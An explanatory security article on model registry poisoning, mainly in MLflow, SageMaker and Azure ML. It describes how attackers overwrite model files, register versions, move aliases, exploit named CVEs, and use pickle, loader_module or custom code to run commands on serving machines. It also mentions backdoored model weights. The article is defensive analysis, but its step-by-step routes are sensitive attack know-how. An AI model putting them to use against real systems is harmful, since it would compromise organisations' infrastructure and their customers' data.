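# Model registry poisoning: how a changed model version runs code in production, and what stops it

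## What is a model registry, and how does a model get from it into production?

A model registry is a catalogue of an organisation's trained machine learning models. It lists the versions of each model and where their files are stored. Other systems use it to find the models they need, such as a web service that answers customers or a nightly job that retrains last month's model on new data. In registry poisoning, someone changes what a registry entry delivers, so the machines that fetch the model load a harmful one instead of the intended one. Many model file formats can carry program code as well as numbers, so a poisoned model can do more than make bad predictions. Its code runs on the machine that loads the file, with whatever access that machine has. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) includes "live model poisoning via compromised model registry"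 among its examples of threats.

### From a training run to a running service

A training program produces a model by adjusting a set of numbers (the weights) until they fit the data. It then writes the model to files that other programs can load, and the saved form is called a serialized model. MLflow, a popular open-source platform for managing models, saves each one as a directory. One file in the directory, MLmodel, describes how to load the model, and another lists the software packages it needs. A typical model built with the Python library scikit-learn is stored in a file called model.pkl, which uses pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run code.

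Next, a person or script registers the model under a name, and the registry creates version 1. Each later model registered under that name gets the next version number. Databricks' *Model Alias*, a reference page for one commercial registry, lists the fields in a version's record, including the model's name, a comment, the ID of the training run and a "source" field, which holds the address of the files.

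A registered version is only a candidate until it is promoted, which means approved for production use. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes promotion as a gated workflow of automated performance tests and manual review. In practice, the manual review is optional. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of MLOps platforms by the software security company JFrog, describes pipelines that watch for new data, train a new model, evaluate it and deploy it if it passes, with no person involved.

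Promoting a model within the registry often means moving a label from one version to another. MLflow calls this label an alias, a name such as "champion" or "production" that points to one version. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* compares aliases to Docker tags and Git branches, which developers move in the same way. MLflow suggests that production systems request a model by its alias instead of its version number. A team can then replace the model behind live traffic by reassigning the alias, without changing the service. As a result, the same request for "production" can return different models at different times.

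The registry does not deploy anything itself. Kubeflow's *Architecture*, which documents the registry of another open-source platform, calls it "a passive repository for metadata". The fetching falls to the serving environment, meaning the machines and containers that load a model and answer requests with it. On KServe, a common serving platform, a small helper container called the storage initializer starts first. It downloads the model files into a local directory, and the model server then reads them from there. pkg.go.dev's *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* (2026) sets out how this works when KServe gets its models through Kubeflow's registry:

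1. The initializer reads the model's name and version from the deployment's configuration.
2. It queries the registry for the real location of the files, for example a cloud storage bucket.
3. It downloads the files from that location.

So the registry supplies an address, and the files travel by another road.

Unlike ordinary software, a model is usually stored outside the container image, the fixed package from which a container starts. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, gives the reasons: models are large, teams retrain them on a different schedule from the serving code, and different people produce the models and the code. The service therefore downloads the model each time a pod starts. (A pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes, the system underneath KServe, starts together.) Under heavy load, the platform launches extra pods, and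 each one repeats the download, which took 40.7 minutes for a 140-gigabyte model in Kliukovkin's tests.

Some exceptions affect how fast a changed file spreads. If the model server's container restarts within the same pod, the initializer does not run again and the server reuses its existing copy. Some organisations package models as container images, which each machine can cache. With the image cached, an additional copy of the 140-gigabyte model started in 11.7 seconds, and a change to a storage bucket would not have reached it. But Kliukovkin describes loose files in a bucket or on a model hub as the prevailing pattern.

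The last step is loading, in which a library function called the loader reads the downloaded files and rebuilds the model in memory. If the files contain code, it typically runs at this point.

### The entry and the files

Suppose a bank uses a model called "fraud-scorer" to flag suspicious card payments. The alias "production" points to the current version, version 7. Its three files, MLmodel, model.pkl and requirements.txt, are in one folder of a cloud storage bucket. Whenever a serving container starts, it looks up "production" in the registry, gets the folder's address, downloads the files and loads the model. Containers start often, because new ones are needed at busy hours, after a machine fails and after each release of the surrounding software. Only the bank's machine learning engineers can edit the registry, but the training job and the data science team can write to the bucket.

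| | Registry entry | Files in the artifact store |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Name "fraud-scorer", version 7, alias "production", address of the folder | MLmodel, model.pkl, requirements.txt |
| Who can write | Machine learning engineers | The training job and the data science team |
| Effect of a change | The next container to start may fetch a different folder | The next container to start fetches different contents from the same folder, and the entry still reads "version 7" |

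The split between the two columns is standard. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* puts the records in a database and the model files in an artifact store, often a cloud bucket, because the files are too large for the database and people need them less often. In Amazon's hosted version of MLflow, the database runs in an account that belongs to Amazon's service, and the files are stored in a bucket in the customer's account, according to AWS's *Accelerate generative AI development using managed MLflow on Amazon SageMaker AI*.

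Two stores usually mean two sets of permissions, and a permission on one need not bring a permission on the other. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, shows how much this matters. Hawkins works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems at their request, and describes poisoning a model in SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service. The attack needed full access to S3, Amazon's file storage, but only read access to SageMaker. Credentials of that kind cannot edit a registry entry, and the attack did not require it. Reading SageMaker's records was enough to find the files, and write access to the storage was enough to replace them. (Full S3 access is one of Amazon's ready-made permission bundles and covers every bucket. Read and write access to the one relevant bucket would presumably have done as well.)

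At the bank, a data scientist who isn't allowed to promote models can still change what "production" delivers by overwriting model.pkl. An engineer with no permissions on the bucket can move the alias back to version 5, and the next container will load that version.

How separate the two permissions are depends on the setup. By default, users send their files to the MLflow server, which passes them to the artifact store and is the only party with the storage credentials. MLflow's documentation warns that this in effect gives users the server's own access to every artifact it can reach. A login to the server can therefore give someone access to the files even if the bank never gave them a bucket credential. In the other setup, users write straight to the bucket with their own credentials. This keeps file traffic off the server, but the documentation says it "might not be a good practice for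 access and security governance". Anyone who reviews only the list of people with registry rights will miss those who can write directly to the bucket, and may misjudge how much access the people on the list have.

### Digests, checksums and signatures

If a file can change while its entry stays the same, the obvious remedy is a way to detect the change. People often confuse three common terms related to this.

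A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents. According to one definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest, so digests can be used to check whether a file has changed. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) writes this check formally. The producer of a file *A* records its digest *d* = *H*(*A*), where *H* is the function that computes digests. Whoever later receives a file *A′* computes *d′* = *H*(*A′*), and if *d′* ≠ *d*, the file has changed. An attacker who can replace both the file and its recorded digest can still pass the check, because the new pair will match. A match also doesn't mean that the file is safe. If model.pkl was already malicious when the bank recorded its digest, the file will pass the check as long as it stays unchanged.

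A checksum is also a short value computed from data, but the word covers weaker functions too. NIST's *cyclic redundancy check* entry describes a common type that is not cryptographic and is meant to catch accidental changes, such as transmission errors. Someone who deliberately alters a file can adjust it so that this type of checksum stays the same. However, the term is used loosely. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends "checksum verification" to mean comparing SHA-256 values, which are digests in the strict sense.

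A signature is a cryptographic statement that ties a digest to a signer and that others can verify. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists three services it provides: it shows where the data came from, shows that nobody has altered the data since, and stops the signer from later denying the signature. The signer uses a private key, which an attacker with write access to the bucket would not normally hold. Dhekne distinguishes signatures from a less demanding scheme in which producer and verifier share one secret. That scheme also defeats an outsider who swaps both file and digest, but any holder of the secret can produce a valid tag, so the tag doesn't show which of them did.

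In MLflow, a "model signature" describes the inputs a model accepts and the outputs it returns, and is not a cryptographic signature. Databricks' main catalogue requires a model signature for every registered version, but meeting that requirement does not by itself give a model any cryptographic protection.

### What the attacker has, and what the attacker wants

To poison a registry, an attacker first needs some access to the MLOps platform, the tools an organisation uses to train, store and deploy its models. This may be a registry password, a key to the bucket or control of a data scientist's laptop. Hawkins lists the usual sources of such credentials: shared drives, internal wikis, workstations, public code repositories, phishing and old data leaks. In one of the team's scenarios, the attacker moved from a data scientist's workstation to an Azure notebook (a web page for running code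 step by step) and found the MLflow password there in plain text. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a password. JFrog reported in 2024 that several open-source platforms had no built-in login or left it to the user to add one.

The attacker's goal is to run code in the serving or training environment. This is useful even to someone already inside, because their starting access is often limited. A data scientist's account at the bank can write to a bucket, but it probably cannot log in to the machines that score live card payments. Those machines, however, will fetch and load whatever the bucket holds. Both of Hawkins's poisoning scenarios, one on SageMaker and one on Azure, ended with an interactive command shell on the machine that served the model. From there an attacker can read the data that customers send to the model, and may find credentials for other cloud systems in the machine's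 environment variables. The attacker has to wait for a machine to load the swapped file, which at the bank happens at the next container start.

Malware on public model hubs is a different attack from registry poisoning, but it can lead to it. Anyone can publish a model on a hub such as Hugging Face, so the attacker uploads a malicious file with an attractive description and hopes that somebody will download it. In JFrog's account, a data scientist loads the hub model, which gives the attacker a foothold inside the company. The attacker then uses the data scientist's stored credentials to take over the private registry and adds code to the models already in it, which servers and colleagues load in the course of ordinary work. The hub attack depends on someone choosing an unfamiliar model, but a victim of registry poisoning is loading its own model under its usual name, so advice to avoid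 untrusted models is not much help to the bank.

An attacker can also alter a model's weights so that it gives wrong answers, without running any code. The altered fraud-scorer might approve every payment to one merchant and otherwise behave normally. JFrog gives the example of a poisoned model that recommends the attacker's own software package to anyone who asks for a good one. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models as they load, treats such backdoored models as a central threat and assumes that the attacker may tamper with them in transit, on the user's storage or at the hub. This attack needs much the same access as registry poisoning, since anyone who can overwrite model.pkl can plant either code or bad weights, but the defences overlap less. A digest recorded out of the attacker's reach would expose both changes, because both alter the file. A file format that cannot hold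 code would keep the attacker's program off the bank's servers, but it would not stop the altered model from approving the merchant's payments.

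## How can an attacker change a model that is already registered?

A serving container that loads the "production" model relies in turn on an alias, a version record, a folder of files and its own downloaded copy. An attacker who can write to any of these can change which model the container loads. The permissions needed and the evidence left behind vary widely. Most of the attacks below leave the registry entry unchanged.

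### Overwriting the files in the artifact store

The 2025 research by Hawkins for IBM X-Force Red covers seven attacks on machine learning platforms. Two of them poison a model, one on Amazon SageMaker and one on Azure ML, Microsoft's equivalent service. The team had performed all seven in client engagements. Hawkins doesn't report the number of engagements or the success rate, so the work is good evidence that the attacks are practical but only weak evidence of how many companies they would succeed against.

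Both poisoning scenarios assume that the attacker already has valid credentials. On SageMaker these are AWS access keys, which in the companion scenario on model theft come from the company's public GitLab account. On Azure the attacker tricks a data scientist with device code phishing. Device code sign-in is meant for devices that are hard to type on, such as televisions. The user enters a short code on a genuine Microsoft page, and Microsoft signs the device in. In the phishing attack, the data scientist enters a code from the attacker's session, so the attacker receives an access token and can use Azure ML as the data scientist. The research does not measure how hard it is to steal the keys or the token.

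The remaining steps are nearly the same on both platforms:

1. The attacker lists the registered models and picks one.
2. The attacker follows the model's record to its files and downloads them. According to Hawkins's conference slides, a SageMaker registry entry points to a training job, and the job's output is in an S3 bucket.
3. Among the files, the attacker looks for a format that can run code on loading. In both scenarios it was a pickle file, model.pkl.
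4. The attacker puts code into that file and packages the model as it was before.
5. The attacker uploads the result to the original location, over the original files.

On both platforms, the code runs once the company deploys the model, giving the attacker a command shell on the deployment endpoint (the serving machine). Hawkins notes that the shell may run in a training environment instead if a training job loads the model first. From an Azure endpoint, the attacker could also replace the model again.

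The demonstration replaces model.pkl with a file made only to run the attacker's code. Hawkins advises testers to try this outside production, to limit harm to the business. A fraud-scoring model replaced this way would presumably stop scoring payments, and the bank would soon investigate. The research also mentions appending the code to the existing model instead. A real attacker would probably prefer this method, because the service could keep giving its usual answers while the attacker used the shell.

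IBM's published tool MLOKit automates listing, downloading and uploading on both SageMaker and Azure ML, so an attacker with the right credentials needs little knowledge of how either platform arranges its files. The research demonstrates only theft on MLflow, where a password found in a notebook was enough to download the registered models. But the slides show that on all three platforms, a registry entry points to a training run and the model files come from that run. Anyone who can write to the storage behind an MLflow registry could presumably make the same swap.

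#### Why read access to the registry was enough

In the SageMaker scenarios from the research, an attacker needed read access to S3 and SageMaker to steal a model, and also needed write access to S3 to poison it. Another scenario, which took over a SageMaker notebook machine by attaching a start-up script, required full administrative access to SageMaker. Guarding SageMaker administrator accounts closely would make the notebook attack harder, but anyone who can write to the model bucket could still reach the deployment endpoints.

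The swap also leaves the registry entry unchanged. For example, an attacker could carry out the same attack on version 7 of fraud-scorer using credentials stolen from a data scientist who can also read the registry. On Monday, the folder for version 7 holds the model.pkl that the engineers tested and approved. On Tuesday, the attacker uploads a different model.pkl to the same folder. On Wednesday, traffic rises, and a new pod requests the "production" model and loads Tuesday's file.

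| | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Alias "production" | Version 7 | Version 7 |
| Source address | The version 7 folder | The version 7 folder |
| Training run | The run that produced version 7 | The same run |
| Approval | Given for version 7 | Still in force |
| model.pkl in the bucket | The approved file | The attacker's file |

The registry record still correctly shows that version 7 came from that training run and that an engineer approved it. But the accuracy scores from the run describe a file that is no longer in the folder, and the approval now applies to contents that nobody at the bank has reviewed. The promotion process doesn't run again because no new version has been registered.

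An engineer who moves the alias back to version 6 would avoid this particular file. But if the attacker has also overwritten the folder for version 6, production would still run the attacker's code after the rollback. The credentials in the SageMaker scenario would let the attacker overwrite both folders, since they cover the whole bucket.

Evidence of the change remains in storage. The new model.pkl has a later modification time and a different digest, and if the bucket keeps old copies of its files, the original is still there for comparison. Storage logs can also record the upload. Hawkins's detection query for SageMaker poisoning covers five kinds of event, and only the upload to S3 is a write.

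### Registering a new version

An attacker with rights in the registry itself can add a version 8 instead of changing version 7. They put the harmful files in a folder and register the new version with its source field pointing to that folder.

MLflow offers optional user accounts with several permission levels. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, adding a version to an existing model requires permission to update that model, which comes with the EDIT level. The default level for all users is READ, so an ordinary account can view fraud-scorer but cannot add a version to it.

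It may be easy for an attacker to get an account with more permissions. MLflow lets users save their password in an unencrypted file on their own computer, and its login page doesn't limit login attempts. When a team first turns on user accounts, MLflow also creates an administrator account that can change every model on the server. The default password for this account is in the public documentation. *mlflow@2.22.5*, the security company Snyk's list of known flaws in that MLflow release, includes the default password as a separate critical flaw.

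Version 8 does not affect the bank's live service at first, because the "production" alias still points to version 7. Some services load the newest version instead of using an alias, and those would load version 8 the next time they load the model. For other services, a person or an automated process has to promote version 8 first. In the fully automatic pipelines that JFrog described, good test results are enough for promotion. If version 8 contains version 7's weights and some added code, its predictions will be identical, so it will do as well in the tests as version 7 did.

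The attacker's code can also run before the version is promoted. The evaluation job has to load version 8 to measure its accuracy, and loading it can run the code. Even if a reviewer later rejects the version, the attacker has already reached the evaluation machine and any data and credentials on it.

Registering a new version leaves more evidence than swapping a file, because the registry lists the new version with its own source address. In MLflow, deleting a version requires a higher permission level than creating one, so an intruder whose account has only EDIT permission cannot remove the new version. But if a team retrains every night, new versions are routine, and an attacker who controls the training job could register one that looks like all the others.

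Another X-Force Red scenario suggests how an attacker might get that far. The attacker finds an access token for the company's code repositories on a shared drive, then edits a file that defines how MLflow runs a training project. The training automation fetches and runs the new code, which gives the attacker a shell on the SageMaker training machine. Hawkins notes that the environment variables on such machines often include credentials for the MLflow server. The attacker could use these to register version 8 under the training job's identity, possibly even with the usual folder as its source address.

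### Moving an alias

Moving "production" from version 7 to version 8 completes the attack above, without waiting for a pipeline or a reviewer.

A team might expect this step to need a stronger permission than adding a version, since one proposes a model and the other puts it into service. Under MLflow's username and password scheme, both need the same update right on the registered model:

| Action on a registered model | Right needed | Lowest level that includes it |
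|---|---|---|
| Look up which version an alias points to | Read | READ |
| Create a version | Update | EDIT |
| Point an alias to a version | Update | EDIT |
| Delete an alias | Delete | MANAGE |
| Delete a version | Delete | MANAGE |

An attacker who steals one EDIT account can therefore register version 8 and redirect the "production" alias to it, which can give them control of the serving machines. The same account could not delete the alias, even though deletion would do less harm, at worst interrupting the service.

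An attacker can also move the alias back to an older version. Suppose the bank retired version 5 because criminals had learned which payments it missed. Pointing "production" to version 5 again restores that weakness. The version 5 files are unchanged, so any digest or signature made for them would still match. This does not run the attacker's code unless version 5 already contained some, but it may be enough to commit fraud.

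Anyone who looks at the registry can see that the "production" alias now points to a different version. But engineers move the alias at every release and again when a release goes badly, so the change does not by itself suggest an attack. To recognize one, a reviewer has to know which version should be in production or have a log that shows who moved the alias and when.

### Using a flaw in the registry software

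A flaw in the registry software can give an attacker access that nobody granted, whereas the routes so far rely on permissions the organisation granted. The clearest example is CVE-2026-2651 in MLflow (a CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw). The official record, MITRE's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), appeared on 25 May 2026 and lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10.

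The flaw affects MLflow's default setup, in which uploads pass through the server, which controls who may write where. The sender uploads large files by multipart upload, splitting each file into pieces that the server side reassembles. MLflow handled these uploads at different web addresses from ordinary uploads.

*CVE-2026-2651*, an analysis by the security company SentinelOne, traces the mistake to a short list in the server's code. The server compared the start of each request's address with this list to decide whether to check the user's permission for the files involved. The list included the addresses for ordinary uploads but not those for multipart uploads, so any logged-in user could make a multipart upload to any location, including other users' folders. The fix added two lines to the list.

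Suppose the bank's security team had removed the data scientists' direct access to the bucket and sent all uploads through MLflow, with each user limited to particular folders. An analyst with only read access to fraud-scorer could still use this flaw to replace model.pkl. The server would refuse an ordinary upload but accept the same file as a multipart upload and overwrite the original. The attack would then proceed as on SageMaker, with version 7's registry entry unchanged even though the file it points to has been replaced.

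The severity score in MITRE's record reflects this chain. It is based on an attack over the network that needs only low privileges and has low complexity. The scored attack also requires action by someone else, presumably because a victim has to load the poisoned model, and its damage spreads beyond the flawed component. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added that a proof of concept existed and that the flaw did not lend itself to automated attacks.

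The flaw matters only where an organisation has turned on MLflow's user accounts and relies on them to limit each user's access. On a server without logins, anyone who could reach the server could already write to it.

#### Which versions are affected?

The official description contradicts itself. It lists versions up to and including 3.10.1.dev0 as affected, but says version 3.10.0 fixes the issue. In Python's numbering, 3.10.1.dev0 comes after 3.10.0, so the affected range includes the fixed version. The databases that organisations use to check their software also differ. Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package* (2026) ends the affected range just before 3.10.0, while OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, extends it to 3.10.1.

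| Source | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, description | Up to and including 3.10.1.dev0 | 3.10.0 |
| MITRE, list of affected versions | Below 3.10.0 | Not listed separately |
| Snyk | Below 3.10.0 | 3.10.0 |
| OSV, version range | Up to and including 3.10.1 | Not listed separately |

The confusion probably comes from the original bug report. According to an excerpt on Vulners, a site that collects security reports, the reporter tested a nightly development build labelled 3.10.1.dev0. The CVE number dates from 18 February 2026, five days before MLflow released 3.10.0, so the build was probably older than the finished 3.10.0 despite its higher number. Developers often give their working copy the next version number as soon as they set a release aside for final testing.

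SentinelOne identifies the fix as MLflow change 20919, "Auth support for MPU endpoints". Its page has a notice that AI generated the text, but MLflow's release notes for 3.10.0 also list the change. Releases before 3.10.0 are therefore affected, and 3.10.0 and later releases contain the fix. A development build labelled 3.10.1.dev0 may or may not contain it, depending on the day it was made. A scanner that relies on the OSV range would wrongly flag 3.10.0 and 3.10.1.

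The fix was available three months before the official record appeared, but few users could have known it was important, because the release notes list it only by number in a long list of "small bug fixes and documentation updates". A team that postponed the upgrade in February had no public warning until late May that any of its users could overwrite any model.

#### Related flaws

GitHub's *MLflow allows low privilege users to delete any artifact* (2024) describes an earlier, similar error in MLflow versions before 2.10.1. The server failed to check deletion requests properly, so users with only EDIT permission on an experiment could delete artifacts. The 3.10.0 release that fixed multipart uploads also added permission checks to another set of addresses through which the server handles artifacts. Each way of reaching the files needs its own permission check, which developers can miss when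 they add a feature.

Two other flaws could also help an attacker. Snyk lists one, also fixed in 3.10.0, that let any logged-in user search the records of models they had no right to see. Those records include the source addresses, which would show an attacker which folder to overwrite. The other, fixed in the first test release of 3.11.0, involved the MLmodel file that accompanies each model. An attacker could write one that ran a script in the browser of anyone who viewed it in MLflow's web pages, and the script could act on that person's behalf. At the bank, a data scientist with no registry rights could place such a file in the bucket and wait for an engineer to view it. The script might then use the engineer's session to move the alias.

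The most serious flaws give the attacker control of the registry server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1640* (2026) describes one, with a severity of 8.1, in which a remote attacker could run code on an MLflow server without logging in, through the function that creates models. The intruder could probably then use the server's storage credentials and its access to the registry database to change the files, version records and aliases together so that they match.

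### Altering a downloaded copy in a shared temporary directory

An attacker can also change a model's files after they are downloaded from the artifact store. MLflow may download the files into a temporary directory before a program loads the model. Anyone who can write to that directory can replace a file before the program reads it.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026) names two MLflow functions that created temporary directories with loose permissions until the spring of 2026. One let every user of the machine write to the directory, and the other let every member of the owner's group do so. An attacker with an account on the machine could alter a pickled object in one of these directories, and the program would run the attacker's code when it loaded the object.

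The danger is greatest where several machines share a network drive, because an account on any of them may be able to reach the files. GitLab gives Databricks as an example of an environment that has such a drive by default. Snyk treats the flaw as exploitable only on shared network drives with default settings. That description is too narrow to be safe for a team sharing one large machine, since loose permissions on a local disk also let other users write there.

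OSV's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.0, two points below the multipart flaw. The attacker needs a local account, and the attack is harder to carry out, probably because the attacker has to make the change between download and loading. The attack needs no action from a victim beyond running the job as usual.

Suppose the bank's nightly training job starts from version 7 of fraud-scorer and runs on a cluster that many teams share. A contractor has an account on the cluster but no access to the registry or the bucket. When the job downloads version 7, the contractor replaces the temporary copy of model.pkl with a file that contains their own code, and the job loads it. The code now runs as the training job, which is allowed to write to the bucket, so it can overwrite the stored model.pkl. The next serving container will load that file and run the contractor's code in the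 live payment service.

During the first of those steps, the registry and the artifact store are both intact. A check that compares the stored model.pkl with its recorded digest will pass, and so will a check made as the file arrives on the machine. Only a check on the exact bytes the program is about to load would detect the change.

OSV and GitLab both list every version before 3.11.0 as affected, and Snyk places the fix in 3.11.0rc1, a test release. MLflow's list of releases goes from 3.10.1 on 5 March 2026 to 3.11.1 on 7 April, with no finished 3.11.0 between them, so in practice a team needs 3.11.1 or later. The public record appeared on 18 May, about six weeks after 3.11.1 was released.

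An earlier fix had also missed this flaw. In 2025, MLflow's developers fixed CVE-2025-10279, in which a related function created temporary directories with insecure permissions. An attacker who could write to the machine's general temporary folder could get Python files to run while MLflow was preparing a model's software environment. According to Snyk, the fix arrived in the first test release of 3.4.0. It did not change the two other functions, so teams that upgraded because of the first warning were still exposed to much the same attack.

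### The routes compared

The table applies each route to version 7 of fraud-scorer. The permissions for new versions and aliases come from MLflow's username and password scheme.

| Route | Permission needed | What changes in the registry record | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite files in the artifact store | Write access to the storage, plus a way to find the right folder, such as read access to the registry | Nothing | Version 7, approved as before. The bucket shows a later modification time and a different digest for model.pkl |
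| Register a new version | Update right on the model | Version 8 appears, with its own source address | An extra version, which may look like routine retraining |
| Move an alias | Update right on the model | "production" points to version 8, or back to an older version | A different version in production, as after any release or rollback |
| Use the multipart upload flaw (MLflow before 3.10.0) | Any login to a server that handles the files for its users | Nothing | Version 7, approved as before. The bucket shows a changed file, and the upload came through the MLflow server |
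| Alter a copy in a shared temporary directory (MLflow before 3.11.0) | An account that can write to the directory, on the same machine or a shared drive | Nothing | Nothing unusual in the registry or the bucket. Only the temporary copy differs |

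## Why can loading a model run an attacker's code?

Each route ends with a trusted machine loading files that an attacker chose. The best-known way for such files to run code is through pickle, the format of fraud-scorer's model.pkl, but a model folder can carry code in several other ways.

### How pickle rebuilds a model

In memory, a scikit-learn model is a set of Python objects that refer to one another, such as tables of numbers, settings and column names. Pickle saves them as a small program for rebuilding them, and loading the file means running that program. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the interpreter that runs it, which is part of Python and is called the Pickle Machine. It works through the file in order:

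1. The loader opens the file, and the machine starts at the first instruction.
2. Many instructions only put a piece of data, such as a number or a word, on a stack (a pile with the newest item on top).
3. An import instruction takes the name of a Python function or class, finds it among the modules on the computer and puts it on the stack.
4. A call instruction runs that function with arguments from the stack and puts the result on the stack.
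5. Other instructions fill in the details of the objects built so far.
6. At the stop instruction, the machine hands the top item on the stack to the program that asked for the model.

Steps 3 and 4 exist because some objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone. Python therefore lets a class choose a function to restore its objects. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a class for weights that saves a file name and a function for reading that file. When a program saves the model, pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the model file. When a program loads the model, pickle calls the function with those arguments.

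By default, the machine accepts the name of any function it can import. An attacker can therefore write a file that imports a function for running operating system commands and calls it with any command they choose. The file does this with the same two instructions that restore a table of weights.

A pickle program has no branching instructions, so it runs straight through from start to finish (Applegate and Kellas, 2026, *PickleFuzzer*). This hardly restricts an attacker, because one call can start a much longer program written in an ordinary programming language.

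The harmful call happens at step 4, before the loader returns a model at step 6 and before the service can answer any requests, so checking the finished model would be too late. The finished model may also look normal, because code appended to a pickle, the variant Hawkins mentions, can leave the original instructions intact.

People have publicized this danger since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle data "that could have been tampered with", as quoted by skops, a library that offers an alternative format. That warning fits a poisoned registry better than the usual advice not to load files from strangers.

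Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Applegate and Kellas report that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion over about two years. These figures are for a public hub, and the share in companies' private registries could be higher or lower.

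### Code outside the pickle file

Even if the bank stopped using pickle, its MLflow models could still run code when loaded. MLflow has a general format called PyFunc, which lets a program load a model the same way regardless of which library produced it. This works because MLflow requires the model's MLmodel file to include a field called loader_module, which names the Python module that can load the model. For fraud-scorer, this is MLflow's own module for scikit-learn.

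An attacker who can edit the MLmodel file can name a different module. HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026), an advisory from an AI security company, sets out the order of events when a program loads such a model from a registry:

1. MLflow looks up the model's address and downloads its files.
2. It reads the MLmodel file.
3. If that file lists a directory of packaged code, MLflow puts the directory first among the places where Python looks for modules.
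4. MLflow imports the module named in loader_module. Because the model's own directory comes first, Python can pick a module that arrived with the model.
5. Importing a module runs the statements in it, so the attacker's code runs.
6. Only then does MLflow call the function that loads the model.

The advisory, published on 8 September 2026 as CVE-2026-79721, rates the severity at 8.6.

At the bank, an attacker could use this method without touching model.pkl, by adding one Python file to the folder and changing two settings in MLmodel. A digest recorded only for model.pkl would still match, so an integrity check has to cover every file in the folder and detect any extra ones.

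MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* lists other kinds of model that run code when loaded. A team can package a directory of its own Python code with a model, and that code can run when the loader imports from it. Models built with LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, may have a settings file that names classes for the loader to import and construct. In the Models From Code format, the saved model is a Python file, and loading the model runs the file. MLflow recommends this format as the pickle-free option for custom Python models, but an attacker who can overwrite the file can still run their own code when the model is loaded.

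Loading a language model can also run Python files that come with it. Many language models use Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, which has built-in code for common designs. A model with an unusual design needs its own Python files, which the user allows to run by turning on an option called trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Of these models, 64.4% were for text generation, so a company that runs its own language models is more likely to encounter custom code than the overall figure suggests. Once a company has turned the option on for a model it trusts, if an attacker replaces the Python files in the company's copy, the new files will be allowed to run too.

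CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a flaw in the option itself, CVE-2026-80047, which affects versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library. One function saved a model's Python file to a local cache before asking whether the user trusted it. Refusing stopped the code from running, but the file stayed on the disk, and a later, trusted load might use it if it reused the same cache path. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, knew of no patch when it published the note on 1 September.

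Even the file that lists the software a model needs can carry an attacker's code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-423* (2026), MLflow 3.8.0 copied entries from this dependency file straight into a system command when it deployed the model into the machine's existing software environment. An attacker could therefore write an entry that ran a command of their choice. This was a programming error, and version 3.8.1 fixed it.

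### The 2024 advisories: a flaw or documented behaviour?

HiddenLayer had raised the same basic problem in MLflow two years before the PyFunc advisory. On 4 June 2024 it published a set of advisories that includes HiddenLayer's *Cloudpickle and Pickle Load on Sklearn Model Load Leading to Code Execution* (2024). Eight of its CVE numbers concern loading a model. In each case an attacker puts a malicious pickle object into a model, and the object's code runs on the machine of whoever loads it. (Cloudpickle is a variant of pickle that can save more kinds of Python object.)

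| CVE number | Type of model | Affected since MLflow version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-37052 and 37053 | scikit-learn, saved with cloudpickle or pickle | 1.1.0 |
| CVE-2024-37054 | PyFunc | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2024-37055 | pmdarima (time series forecasts) | 1.24.0 |
| CVE-2024-37056 | LightGBM models with a scikit-learn interface | 1.23.0 |
| CVE-2024-37057 | TensorFlow Keras models with custom objects | 2.0.0rc0 |
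| CVE-2024-37058 | LangChain agents | 2.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-37059 | PyTorch | 0.5.0 |

Two more vulnerabilities in the series affect people who run a shared MLflow project. CVE-2024-37060 involves a pickle file inside the project, and CVE-2024-37061 involves a command in its configuration file. HiddenLayer rated the severity of all ten vulnerabilities in the series at 8.8.

HiddenLayer first wrote to MLflow on 20 December 2023 and sent four reminders before MLflow acknowledged receipt on 27 February 2024. HiddenLayer's timeline records no fix before publication. GitLab's *CVE-2024-37059* (2024), last updated in September 2025, still describes the PyTorch problem as affecting "version 0.5.0 or newer".

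Loading a model may always have been meant to run code, which would help explain why there is no clean fix. Databricks' *Package your model for Model Serving* presents PyFunc as a way to package any Python code and suggests it for users who want to deploy "fully custom code as a model". HiddenLayer's 2026 advisory dates the PyFunc behaviour to MLflow's first version, 0.0.1. On this view, an MLflow model is a program, and loading one from a stranger is the same mistake as installing a stranger's software.

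HiddenLayer argues that the loader imports whatever module the model's files name, without checking whether the module is approved or trusted. Someone who asks for a fraud model may reasonably expect only weights. Others have reported similar problems. huntr, a site that pays for reports of software flaws, lists an April 2026 report of code execution through the PyFunc loader and marks it as a duplicate of an earlier one.

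Both descriptions are accurate, but a team that thinks of the behaviour as a flaw may expect an upgrade to remove it. MLflow has instead added a setting that blocks models that run code, though it still allows them by default so that existing ones keep working.

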